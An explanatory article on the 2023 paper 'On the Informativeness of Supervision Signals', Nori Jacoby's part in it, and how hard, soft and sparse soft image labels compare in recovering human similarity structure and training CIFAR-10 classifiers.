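# Nori Jacoby and "On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals"

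## The paper, Jacoby's part in it, and the kinds of human labels it compares

In supervised learning, a computer model learns from examples that people have labelled. A label can be as simple as the word "dog" for a photograph, or it can include more detail, such as an estimate of how much the animal also looks like a wolf. In *On the informativeness of supervision signals* (2023), Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues compare these kinds of label, which they call supervision signals. They ask how much a model can learn from each kind about the way people mentally arrange the things they label, and when a more detailed label is worth the extra cost. Nori Jacoby, who studies music and perception, is one of the paper's ten authors.

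How much richer labels help depends mainly on the amount of data. With many labelled images and few classes, a bare class name carries about as much information as a richer label. Richer labels help when labelled examples are scarce, or when the model has to handle images that differ from the ones it trained on. Sucholutsky and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument, simulations, and experiments that draw on more than a million annotations from online workers. As a rule of thumb for people planning a dataset, they suggest softer labels for one-shot learning (one labelled example per class) and "less-than-one-shot" learning (fewer examples than classes), and harder labels for many-shot learning (many examples per class).

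### The supervision signals

A *hard label* is a single class. For example, a person might see a photograph of a dog that could pass for a wolf and have to choose between dog, wolf, coyote, cat and truck. If they choose "dog", the label in numerical form is a 1 for dog and a 0 for every other class. It doesn't include any doubt the person had, so this dog gets the same label as an unmistakable poodle.

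A *soft label* gives every class a weight for how well it fits. The label for the wolfish dog might put most of the weight on dog, a fair amount on wolf, some on coyote and almost none on truck. Collecting such a label takes more work because the person has to consider every class. A *sparse soft label* keeps the weights only for the few classes that fit best and sets the rest to zero. When collecting labels, a researcher mainly chooses how many classes to keep, since the size of the dataset and the number of classes are usually fixed beforehand. The label ranges from nearly a hard one when few classes are kept to an ordinary soft one when all of them are.

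*Label smoothing* turns a hard label into something that looks like a soft label, without further human input. It takes a little weight from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over the others. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models*, write the formula as (1 − ε)v + ε(1 − v)/(k − 1), where v is the hard label, k the number of classes and ε the share of weight to move. With five classes and ε = 0.2, a picture labelled dog gets 0.80 for dog and 0.05 for each other class. Truck gets as much weight as wolf, and every picture labelled dog gets the same numbers.

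With invented weights for the soft labels, the photograph's four possible labels look like this:

| Label | Dog | Wolf | Coyote | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, after smoothing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Soft | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sparse soft, two classes kept | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People can also compare items directly, without using classes. In a *similarity judgment*, a person sees two pictures and rates how alike they are. The scale in the 2023 paper runs from 0, "completely dissimilar", to 6, "completely similar". The wolfish dog and a real wolf might get a 5, and the dog and a truck might get a 0. In a *triplet judgment*, a person sees three pictures and says which of two is closer to the third, such as whether the dog is more like the wolf or the truck. The answer is a *triplet constraint*, a statement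 of the form "x is closer to y than to z". It doesn't show how much closer, but the person doesn't have to choose a number.

### Representations and how to score them

All these signals are evidence about a *representation*, the position that a person or a model gives an item in an internal space where similar items lie close together. Nobody can observe a person's space directly, so psychologists estimate it. In multidimensional scaling, a decades-old method, they collect similarity ratings for pairs of items, and a computer moves points until the distances between them fit the ratings. Class labels contain some of the same information. If one dog picture has a weight of 0.25 on wolf and another has 0.01, we can infer from the labels alone that the first probably lies nearer to the wolves.

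The first of the paper's two recurring measures is *rank correlation*, which shows how well a recovered representation matches human similarity judgments. It compares two rankings of all pairs of items, one from most to least alike according to people and the other from closest to farthest apart in the recovered representation. The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

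*Cross-entropy* scores a model's predictions against a label, and lower scores are better. To calculate it, you multiply the label's weight for each class by the logarithm of the probability the model gave that class, add up the results and change the sign. On a hard "dog" label, using natural logarithms, a model that gave dog a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.11, and a model that gave it 0.4 scores about 0.92. If both models' top guess is dog, accuracy treats them as equal. Sucholutsky and colleagues prefer cross-entropy for this reason, especially when the correct answer is a soft label.

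### Three versions and a changing list of authors

The paper exists in three versions under the same title. Sucholutsky, Marjieh and Griffiths (2022) wrote the shortest, *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Engineers often pre-train a model to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and then reuse what it has learned for other tasks. This works well, but little theory explained why sorting pictures into classes should produce good representations. The three researchers started from this puzzle, offered an information-theoretic analysis, and tested it in simulations.

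A preprint of November 2022 lists Jacoby as a fourth author and also relies on simulations. The version in the proceedings of the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence has ten authors: Ilia Sucholutsky, Ruairidh Battleday, Katherine Collins, Raja Marjieh, Joshua Peterson, Pulkit Singh, Umang Bhatt, Jacoby, Adrian Weller and Thomas Griffiths. This version adds the experiments with human labels, which use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

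The paper doesn't specify who did what. Jacoby was already listed as an author on the preprint, before the human-label experiments were added, which is weak evidence that supplying data for those experiments probably wasn't the only reason for his authorship.

### Jacoby and PsyNet

Jacoby came to this work from the study of hearing. According to his Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics profile, *Dr. Nori Jacoby*, he studied mathematics and physics and earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He worked in two laboratories there, including that of Naftali Tishby, who co-developed the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping the information relevant to a given question. Jacoby and Tishby applied it to musical harmony in a 2015 paper with Dmitri Tymoczko. Jacoby visited Griffiths's laboratory at Berkeley in 2016,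 and the two published together on visual memory well before the supervision paper.

He went on to lead the Computational Auditory Perception group at the Max Planck Institute in Frankfurt and is now an assistant professor of psychology at Cornell. According to the University of Cambridge, he uses machine learning, large online experiments and fieldwork around the world to study how culture and experience shape perception. He mainly studies music. He also co-wrote later papers on representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same items in the same way.

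The clearest link between Jacoby's own research and the 2023 experiments is PsyNet, a framework that recruits participants online and runs experiments in their web browsers. Sucholutsky and colleagues used it to collect their new soft labels and similarity judgments. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020), which lists Jacoby as last author, introduced PsyNet as a tool still in development. His Max Planck group built it on Dallinger, an open-source platform that, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *PsyNet* page, Jordan Suchow, Tom Morgan and Griffiths first developed. It is unknown whether Jacoby also helped design the labelling tasks.

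The 2020 paper shares more than software with the supervision paper, because it directly compares quick answers that carry little information with slower ones that carry more. Harrison and colleagues wanted to find out what colour people have in mind when they read a word such as "lavender", and to do it with few human answers. An older method shows participants two colours at a time and asks which fits the word better, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. Harrison and colleagues instead gave participants a slider that changed one property of the colour, then passed the result to the next person, who adjusted another property. They tried both methods on eight colour words and had 322 new participants rate the results. The slider method reached better-matching colours, and reached them sooner, even after a correction for the extra time each slider trial takes. The two methods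 differ in other ways, so the slider alone may not explain the gain.

### The price of similarity judgments

The obvious way to learn how people represent a set of images is to ask them how similar the images are, but this takes many questions. A set of N images contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the work. A set of 120 images has 7,140 pairs. A set of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion, as Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) point out in *Words Are All You Need?*, and researchers usually want several judgments per pair because people disagree. By contrast, giving each of those 50,000 images one hard label takes 50,000 answers.

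Hard labels recover only a limited part of the similarity structure. In their study of language models, Marjieh and colleagues used six sets of 120 images for which human similarity ratings already existed. They first treated two images as alike only if they had the same label, which on average explained 31 per cent of the variation in the human ratings. This method treats a tiger as no more like a leopard than like an animal outside the cat family. They then replaced each label with a word embedding, a list of numbers that places related words near each other, but this raised the figure only to 35 per cent. When they also reweighted the numbers to fit some of the human ratings, the embeddings explained 63 per cent of the variation for images left out of the fitting. An image-recognition network given the same treatment explained 49 per cent. So class names can reveal much more about similarity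 when a model uses their meanings, but in this study that also required some human similarity ratings.

*Words Are All You Need?*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, is a much larger test of the same idea. Griffiths and Jacoby are listed last, as joint senior authors. Marjieh and colleagues covered images of animals, furniture and vegetables; audio clips of actors speaking sentences with different emotions; and video clips of human activities. They had similarity ratings for 31,320 pairs. They reused ratings from an earlier study for the 21,420 image pairs and collected about five new judgments for each audio and video pair. The new experiments involved 1,492 participants, and the data release contains 206,339 human judgments.

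They compared three main ways of predicting the ratings:

- **Existing models.** They took 611 pre-trained networks (569 for images, 36 for audio and 6 for video) and measured how close together each network placed two items. This requires no new human answers.
- **Text.** Participants described each item in a sentence or with short tags. A language model turned the words into numbers, and items with similar descriptions counted as similar. The number of descriptions grows in step with the number of items.
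- **Both together.** They joined the numbers from the best language model to those from the five best networks for the medium. They used the human ratings for just 20 items to set the balance between the two.

They scored each method by its correlation with the human ratings and used the agreement among raters as an approximate ceiling. The combined method did best in all three media. Text came second and the networks on their own came last. The combined method came close to the ceiling, but no method reached it. Larger image networks tended to match the human ratings better, with a correlation of 0.39 between size and performance. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures was a weaker predictor of performance, with a correlation of 0.26, and some excellent classifiers predicted similarity poorly.

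Rating every pair among 1,000 video clips five times would take roughly 2.5 million judgments, while collecting about ten captions per clip would take about 10,000 captions. Writing a caption takes longer than rating a pair, but nowhere near 250 times longer.

The ranking may not generalize beyond the people and networks tested. All the descriptions were in English and all the participants in the new experiments lived in the United States, but what people find similar may depend partly on language and culture. The networks were those publicly available in 2022, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap between models and text. The advantage of combining descriptions with networks is probably a more robust result, because it suggests that each captures something about human similarity judgments that the other misses. An attempt to replace people entirely by having a model write the image captions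 gave poor results.

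## How many comparisons a label contains

Similarity judgments are expensive to collect, so it is useful to know how much of the same information class labels contain. If someone labels a photograph "dog", we can infer that for this person the photograph lies closer to the centre of the dogs than to the centre of the trucks. Sucholutsky and colleagues count how many of these triplet constraints a set of labels implies and divide by the number of possible triplet questions. They call the result the *information ratio*.

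### Deriving the counts

Suppose there are n items and k classes. The model represents each class by its centre, so there are n + k points to place. Any three points allow three questions, because any of them can be the one the other two are compared with. There are therefore (n + k)(n + k − 1)(n + k − 2)/2 questions in total. With 10 photographs and 10 classes, there are 3,420.

Labels give two types of constraint. The first compares one item's distances to two class centres. For example, a photograph may be closer to the dog centre than to the truck centre. The second compares two items' distances to the same class centre, as when one photograph is closer to the dog centre than another is.

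In the model, people give each item the hard label of the class with the nearest centre. Each label therefore implies that the item is closer to one centre than to the other k − 1, so n items give n(k − 1) constraints of the first type. If each class contains n/k items, each of them counts as closer to its class's centre than the n − n/k items outside the class. Across all k classes, this gives k × (n/k) × (n − n/k) = n²(1 − 1/k) constraints of the second type.

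A soft label ranks all the classes for its item, so it determines k(k − 1)/2 comparisons between centres. The weights for any one class also rank all the items, which determines n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between items. Adding these over n items and k classes gives kn(n + k − 2)/2 comparisons, if no two weights are equal.

| Items | Classes | Possible questions | Constraints from hard labels | Constraints from soft labels |
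|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3,420 | 180 (5%) | 900 (26%) |
| 100 | 100 | 3,940,200 | 19,800 (0.5%) | 990,000 (25%) |
| 100 | 10 | 647,460 | 9,900 (1.5%) | 54,000 (8%) |
| 10 | 100 | 647,460 | 1,089 (0.2%) | 54,000 (8%) |

The hard-label figure in the last row is approximate, since ten items can't spread evenly over a hundred classes.

### Three regimes

Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the one-shot case, with as many items (n) as classes (k), the ratio falls roughly as 1/(2n) for hard labels but stays near a quarter for soft labels, however large the dataset gets. In the many-shot case, with the number of classes fixed, both ratios fall as 1/n. In the less-than-one-shot case, with the number of items fixed, the ratio falls as 1/k for soft labels and as 1/k² for hard labels.

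The soft-label ratio stays near a quarter because labels settle only questions that involve both items and centres. With equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of all questions involve both, and soft labels settle a third of those. With 100 items in 10 classes, 485,100 of the 647,460 questions involve three items and no centre, and even soft labels settle none of these directly.

From the many-shot result, Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest a reason why pre-training on very large datasets with hard labels works well: the two signals scale in the same way there. But statements about scaling leave out constant factors, and in this case the constant matters. Dividing the soft-label count by the hard-label count gives

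(k/2) × k/(k − 1) × (n + k − 2)/(n + k).

Unless there are very few classes, the last two factors are close to 1, so soft labels yield about k/2 times as many constraints as hard labels, whatever the amount of data. With ten classes, they yield 5 times as many for 10 images and about 5.5 times as many for 1,000. The counts alone therefore don't explain why soft labels should help more when data are scarce. That depends on how the information ratio affects performance.

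Large datasets may supply more constraints than a model needs. Hard labels for ten classes yield 18 constraints per image with 10 images, 99 with 100 and 909 with 1,000. If most of these are redundant, five times as many may add little, and a low information ratio isn't necessarily a sign of poor labels. Another possibility is that performance rises in proportion to the ratio. The gap between the signals would then shrink with more data, from 21 percentage points for 10 images in 10 classes to 7 points for 100 images and less than 1 point for 1,000. This seems less plausible because both signals would perform badly on large datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the success of pre-training.

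Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, also find that more data doesn't remove the relative advantage of soft labels. They studied how fast a model can learn a teacher's class probabilities, rather than recover distances. With S possible inputs, A classes and m labelled samples, the worst-case error falls as √(SA/m) for hard labels and as S/m for soft ones. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs and 10 classes give errors of about 0.32 and 0.01 after 10,000 samples, and about 0.03 and 0.0001 after a million. The relative advantage of soft labels grows with more data, but the absolute gap shrinks because both errors approach zero. The advantage also grows with the number of classes, as it does in the triplet count.

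### Constraints that don't follow from the labels

In the model, the weight a label gives a class is e raised to minus the item's distance from that class's centre, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The constraints that compare one item with two centres follow directly from this definition, but those that compare two items with one centre don't always follow.

If two class centres lie on a line at 0 and 10, a point at 3 is 3 units from the first centre and 7 from the second, so its weight for the first class is 0.982. A point at −5 is 5 and 15 units away, so its weight for the first class is 0.99995. The counting rule ranks the point at −5 as closer to the first centre, but it is farther away. Its weight is higher only because it is so far from the second centre.

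Hard labels have the same problem. A point at −8 belongs to the first class and a point at 6 to the second, yet the point at 6 is nearer to the first centre than the point at −8 is.

This affects most of the count, since comparisons of two items make up more than nine-tenths of the constraints for 100 items in 10 classes. These comparisons should rarely fail when each class forms a tight cluster, but should fail more often when classes are spread out or have several separate clusters. The model's assumption that one centre can stand for each class is doubtful for a class such as "furniture".

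### Constraints that overlap

Many constraints follow from others and add no information. If a photograph is closer to the dog centre than to the wolf centre, and closer to the wolf centre than to the truck centre, it must be closer to the dog centre than to the truck centre, but the count includes all three comparisons. A hard label with ten options carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so the 100 hard labels that yield 9,900 constraints in the table carry at most 332 bits in total.

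Jamieson and Nowak (2011) show in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* that geometry creates further overlap. They imagine adding objects to a map one at a time. Suppose ten objects already have known positions on a flat map, and we want to rank them by their distance from an eleventh. Ten objects can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but the map allows far fewer. For each pair of known objects, a straight line separates the places nearer to one from the places nearer to the other. These 45 lines cut the map into 916 regions, each corresponding to one ranking, so only 916 rankings are possible. Telling these apart takes at least ten yes-or-no answers in the worst case, far fewer than the 45 comparisons available.

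Jamieson and Nowak add up this minimum over all the objects to prove that n objects in d dimensions need at least on the order of dn log n comparisons. The number of possible comparisons grows as n³. They also propose a procedure that skips any comparison whose result follows from earlier ones. In simulations with up to 30 objects in one to three dimensions, it used far fewer comparisons than ordinary sorting, and they conjecture that a constant multiple of dn log n is enough. A later algorithm, in *Revealing the Basis* (2018), matches the lower bound, but fully recovers the arrangement only for certain "ideal" datasets.

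Even ordinary sorting, which ignores the geometry, needs at most n(n − 1) log₂(n − 1) questions. For the 110 points in the table's third row, that is about 81,000 of the 647,460 possible questions.

These savings depend on choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. If the questions are random, Jamieson and Nowak show that settling every comparison takes on the order of n³ of them, almost the full set. Getting most comparisons right is much easier:

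- Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, proved that about nd sampled triplets, or n² if that is smaller, are necessary and sufficient to predict new ones at a fixed error rate.
- Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, found that the number scales as dn log n for random triplets, even if some answers are wrong.
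- Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, studied cases where the two distances in each comparison differ by at least a fixed percentage. A number of triplets proportional to n is then enough, whatever the dimension. The earlier bound for such cases, from Alon and colleagues, was larger by a factor of log n.

Researchers can also predict human judgments from a small fraction of the possible comparisons. Covering every trio among 1,854 objects would take 1.06 billion judgments about which object is the odd one out. According to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 1.46 million judgments, about 0.14 per cent of that total, were enough to predict people's other choices almost as well as the noise in the data allows.

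A 1.5 per cent ratio does not show that hard labels are sufficient. The sampled triplets in these studies cover the whole set of items, while constraints from labels always involve a class centre. Hard labels don't distinguish between two photographs with the same label, so collecting more of them doesn't show which of two dogs looks more like a wolf. The information ratio is better suited to comparing two kinds of label on the same items than to judging whether either is good enough.

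Sucholutsky and colleagues define informativeness as what a "naive learner" could recover if it followed the labels as given and drew no further geometric conclusions. A real network could extract more because it also benefits from assumptions about its inputs, such as that a tiny change to an image rarely changes what it shows. They therefore describe their analysis as "a sort of lower-bound" on the information in a labelled dataset. It can't be a strict lower bound because the count includes some false constraints.

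### What the simulations confirm

Sucholutsky and colleagues used simulations to test how the ratio affects performance, which the counts alone can't show. They varied the number of items and the number of classes from 3 to 90 and used spaces of 5, 25 and 125 dimensions. For each combination, they drew random class centres, scattered items around them in bell-shaped clouds, and calculated each item's hard and soft labels from its distances to the centres.

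They then extracted all constraints of both types and gave them to an algorithm for non-metric multidimensional scaling, which works from comparisons instead of ratings. They calculated the rank correlation between the recovered similarities and the true ones for all items and centres together.

The results matched the predicted regimes, and recovery was better when the information ratio was higher. The algorithm also received the false constraints, so they evidently didn't spoil the method. This is good evidence that the ratio tracks performance under the model's assumptions, but weaker evidence about human labels, because every simulated label followed exactly from the distances and every class formed a single cloud. The simulations also provide little evidence about very large datasets, since they had at most 30 items per class on average, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000.

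A second analysis measured how efficiently soft labels store information. Sucholutsky and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which summarizes data with as few numbers per item as possible, to the true positions. They then measured how many numbers per item were needed to match the performance of soft labels, and called this the labels' effective dimensionality. It correlated with the information ratio at r = 0.734, but was generally much lower than the number of classes. Far fewer than 50 of these numbers can therefore usually match a soft label with 50 weights, which is consistent with the overlap among constraints.

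### When softer labels are worth their price

To compare benefits with costs, Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard label. Labelling n items then costs n units with hard labels and nk with soft ones. They multiply this cost by a factor β, for how much the user cares about money, and subtract the value of the resulting performance. The best signal has the lowest result.

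On these assumptions, a soft label costs k times as much as a hard label and yields about k/2 times as many constraints, so the same money buys about half as many constraints. Soft labels can still be the better purchase when the set of photographs is fixed. In a model without errors, a second hard label for the same photograph adds nothing, so the only way to get more constraints is to pay for softer labels.

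With few items or few classes, soft labels did about as well as hard ones or better, whatever the value of β. With many of both, hard labels were better if cost mattered a lot, and soft labels if performance mattered more. The details depended heavily on how the researchers converted performance into value.

Part of this pattern comes from the cost rule. The extra cost of soft labels is n(k − 1) units, which is 90 for 10 items in 10 classes and 8,010 for 90 items in 90 classes. Because a rank correlation can't exceed 1, the benefit is limited, and for any fixed β above zero the extra cost must eventually outweigh it as the dataset grows. The advice to use softer labels for small datasets therefore depends on labeling cost as well as on how much information the labels contain.

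Sparse soft labels, which keep only the best-fitting classes for each item, often beat both alternatives. The counting rules suggest why. With ten classes, ranking the best class above the rest settles nine comparisons. Identifying the second-best class settles eight more, the third seven more, and so on, while the price per class stays the same. If the items use every class equally often, the totals for 100 items in 10 classes are:

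| Label | Cost in units | Constraints | Share of the soft-label count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 9,900 | 18% |
| Sparse, two classes kept | 200 | 19,600 | 36% |
| Sparse, three classes kept | 300 | 27,750 | 51% |
| Sparse, five classes kept | 500 | 40,750 | 75% |
| Soft | 1,000 | 54,000 | 100% |

Labels that keep two classes cost twice as much as hard labels and provide nearly twice as many constraints. Going from five classes to ten also doubles the cost, but adds only a third more constraints. In the simulations, sparse labels with the right number of classes often did much better than both hard and full soft labels. Sparse labels also consistently beat "top-class" labels, which keep the same few classes for every item. Principal component analysis did better still, so more efficient labels may exist, though people couldn't provide the principal component values directly.

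Zhao and Zhu's analysis also suggests that a little extra information can greatly reduce the error. If the teacher reveals the exact probability of the class it chose, but not of the others, the error falls as SA/m instead of √(SA/m). In the example with 10,000 samples, this lowers the error from about 0.32 to 0.1. But the training method matters, because a simple adaptation of cross-entropy to these partial labels produces a biased model no matter how many samples it is trained on.

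The weakest part of the cost analysis is probably its assumption about how much each type of label costs. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked people for the most likely of ten classes, optionally the second most likely, a probability for each, and any classes that were definitely wrong. This took a median of 32 seconds per image. Hard labels for the same images, from an earlier study, took about 1.8 seconds, not counting the time spent training annotators. The richer label therefore took about 18 times as long, while the cost rule predicts 2 times for two classes and 10 times for a full soft label. A different interface might be faster, and the images were unusually ambiguous, but at that ratio sparse labels lose much of their advantage in the simulations.

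One way to reduce the cost of labeling is to ask annotators for less information. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) points out that people often find it difficult to give accurate probabilities, and proposes adding a single piece of information to each hard label instead.

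## What the experiments with human image labels found

The simulated labels contained no errors, but human annotators make mistakes, disagree with each other and use rating scales differently. To test whether softer labels still help when people provide them, Sucholutsky and colleagues compared several kinds of label for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The images show airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and some are hard to recognise because they are only 32 pixels wide.

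### The label sets

The oldest set of labels comes from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019). They asked 2,571 people to label 200 images each, choosing one class per image, which produced about 51 choices per image. If 40 of 50 people choose "deer" and 10 choose "horse", the soft label gives deer 0.8 and horse 0.2. Sucholutsky and colleagues added two new sets and reused the top-two labels from Collins and colleagues.

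| Label set | What people did | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote labels (CIFAR-10H) | Chose one class | 511,400 |
| Slider labels (CIFAR-10DS) | Set a slider from 0 to 1 for each of the ten classes | Over 500,000 |
| Top-two labels (CIFAR-10S) | Gave probabilities for the one or two likeliest classes and ruled out impossible ones | About 20,000, for 1,000 images |
| Typicality labels (CIFAR-10T) | Saw the correct class and rated how typical of it the image was | Over 350,000 |

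The top-two labels cover only a tenth of the images, so the researchers made two versions, filling in the other 9,000 with either ordinary hard labels or the two highest slider ratings for each image. For the typicality labels, they treated the rating as the probability of the correct class and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other nine classes.

As a control, the researchers applied label smoothing to the original hard labels at two strengths. Weak smoothing moves about 5 per cent of the weight away from the chosen class, roughly as much as the vote labels do on average. Strong smoothing moves about 20 per cent, to match the slider labels. If human labels help only because they are less extreme than hard ones, smoothing should work about as well.

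The human label sets differ in softness, participants, interface and number of people per image, so comparing two sets can't show which of these caused a difference in results.

### Recovering human similarity from the labels

The most direct test of the theory uses human similarity judgments and doesn't involve training a classifier. Sucholutsky and colleagues chose 200 ambiguous images in two groups of 100. For one group they looked for images likely to have very uncertain labels, and for the other, images on which their trained classifiers disagreed. Each group contains 4,950 pairs, so five ratings per pair gave 49,500 similarity judgments across the two groups. The raters saw the pictures without any class names.

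The researchers then ran each label set through the recovery procedure from their simulations and calculated the rank correlation between the result and the human judgments. They measured softness partly by entropy, which is zero for a hard label and highest when all classes have equal weight. Recovery generally improved as the human labels became softer, but declined beyond a certain point. Smoothing did not improve recovery.

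Smoothing could hardly have helped, because it leaves the chosen class with the highest weight and the other nine tied, so the labels yield the same constraints as before. The improvement with human labels is the informative result, because it shows that the weights people give to the less likely classes contain information about which images look alike.

The decline at the soft end is less certain because it depends on a few label sets that differ in many ways. All 200 images are also ambiguous. On clear images, nearly everyone chooses the same class and a vote label is almost a hard label, so the benefit of vote labels would probably be smaller for an ordinary sample.

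Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that the softest labels do worse partly because they contain more errors. In their theory, if a share ε of the answers is wrong, a label set that would otherwise yield T constraints yields only (1 − ε)T. This overstates the value of noisy labels, since at ε = 0.5 the answers are no better than coin flips, but the formula still counts half of them. They estimated each label set's error rate as the share of triplet questions on which the recovered positions disagreed with the similarity judgments. Recovery fell roughly linearly as the error rate rose, as the theory predicts.

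This is weak evidence because both numbers measure the same disagreement. The rank correlation compares the recovered similarities with the human judgments, and the error rate compares the same positions with the same judgments, one triplet at a time. For Kendall's rank correlation, a closely related statistic, the error rate determines the correlation by definition. If 20 per cent of all comparisons between two distances are wrong, the correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. A nearly straight line would therefore appear whatever caused the mismatch. A better test would estimate the error rate separately, for example from how often two groups of annotators give conflicting labels to the same images.

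### Classifiers and unfamiliar images

Sucholutsky and colleagues also trained five image classifier architectures (VGG, ResNet, Wide ResNet, DenseNet and Shake-Shake) on each label set. They trained on 9,000 of the 10,000 images, tested on the other 1,000, and repeated this with different splits until every image had been used for testing.

Jacoby and his coauthors first scored each classifier against every kind of label, including kinds it hadn't trained on. Training on moderately soft labels gave the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases. The exception was testing on slider labels, where softer training labels did better. The pattern was similar for all five designs.

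The researchers suggest a "resonance" between labels and models, in which the best labels are about as uncertain as the models' own predictions. They found a close match for the top-two labels. But cross-entropy training rewards a model for reproducing the uncertainty in its labels, so some match is expected, and the idea remains a hypothesis.

They then tested the classifiers on images from other collections. The most similar were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which these classifiers had not seen, and two versions of CIFAR10.1, a later collection built to resemble CIFAR-10. CINIC-10 has the same classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. The least similar set, ImageNet-Far, has broader classes, so that "deer" includes ibexes and gazelles.

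On the nearer sets, moderately soft labels again performed best. On the two distant sets, soft labels improved relative to hard ones, as Peterson and colleagues had found in 2019. In that study, vote labels lowered the average cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 training images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far.

From this pattern, one might expect the slider labels to be the best choice for unfamiliar images, since they contain a weight for every class. A supplementary experiment found otherwise. Sucholutsky and colleagues varied how many of the slider weights they kept when filling in the top-two labels, with these cross-entropies (lower is better):

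| Classes with a weight | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR10.1 v4 | CIFAR10.1 v6 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Labels with weights for all ten classes did worst on every test set, though the gap between them and labels with two classes shrank from 0.30 on the nearest images to 0.03 on the most distant. Labels with four classes did best on the two distant sets. These results fit the simulations, in which sparse soft labels often beat full ones. They also suggest that people's ratings for the least likely classes add more noise than information, although the table has no margins of error.

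The growing benefit on distant images has a simpler possible explanation than human similarity structure. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes heavily, and classifiers make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. Suppose two models always make the same guesses, but one gives its guess a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.60, and each spreads the remainder evenly over the other nine classes. Their cross-entropies would be:

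| Model | 95% of guesses correct | 50% of guesses correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (0.95) | 0.31 | 2.62 |
| Cautious (0.60) | 0.64 | 1.81 |

The cautious model does worse on familiar images and much better on unfamiliar ones, though it has no extra information about which classes resemble each other. The figures in the second column are close to the change that Peterson and colleagues measured on ImageNet-Far, where accuracy was about 50 per cent.

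Accuracy is more informative here, because lowering a model's confidence doesn't change its top guess. In the 2019 study, vote labels raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on the CIFAR-10 training images and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on ImageNet-Far. So the benefit grew with distance, but it was much smaller than the cross-entropy figures suggest.

### Softness or human information?

The small-data experiment tests the paper's main practical claim, that soft labels help most when examples are scarce. The researchers trained classifiers on 80 or 8 labelled images per class and measured cross-entropy, which is 2.30 for a model that gives every class the same probability.

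| Training labels | 80 per class | 8 per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Vote | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Top-two, rest filled with hard labels | 1.68 | 2.15 |
| Top-two, rest filled from sliders | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Slider | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Weak smoothing | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Strong smoothing | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| Typicality | 2.10 | 2.25 |

With 8 images per class, hard labels beat a uniform guess by 0.10, and the best human labels beat it by 0.18. With 80 images per class, the margins are 0.50 and 0.63. The relative benefit of human labels over hard labels is therefore larger with less data, as the theory predicts.

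But strong smoothing, which uses no human information about the individual image, achieves about two-thirds of the best improvement over hard labels with 80 images per class and seven-eighths of it with 8. Most of the gain may therefore come from making the models less overconfident, so better prediction alone doesn't show that a classifier has learned human similarity structure. The recovery test does separate human information from softness alone, but it shows only that the labels contain the structure, not that a trained classifier learns it. The smallest amount tested was eight images per class, so the experiments didn't test the advice to use softer labels for one-shot and less-than-one-shot learning.

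Collins and colleagues had found a similar effect with a cruder control. They trained classifiers on about 7,000 images and changed the labels of only 900, most of them ambiguous. When they gave all ten classes equal weight in those 900 labels, which removes all information about the image, cross-entropy on held-out vote labels fell from 2.03 to 1.60. Vote labels for the same images lowered it to 1.33, and top-two labels to 1.37. The equal-weight labels, which require no human annotation, therefore gave around 60 per cent of the improvement that vote labels gave.

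The same study suggests that annotators may not need to give probabilities. In a later comparison, Collins and colleagues simulated people who name only the two most likely classes, by giving each class equal weight. These labels scored 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full answers, a difference well within the margin of error. They estimate that naming two classes would take 40 per cent of the time needed for a full answer.

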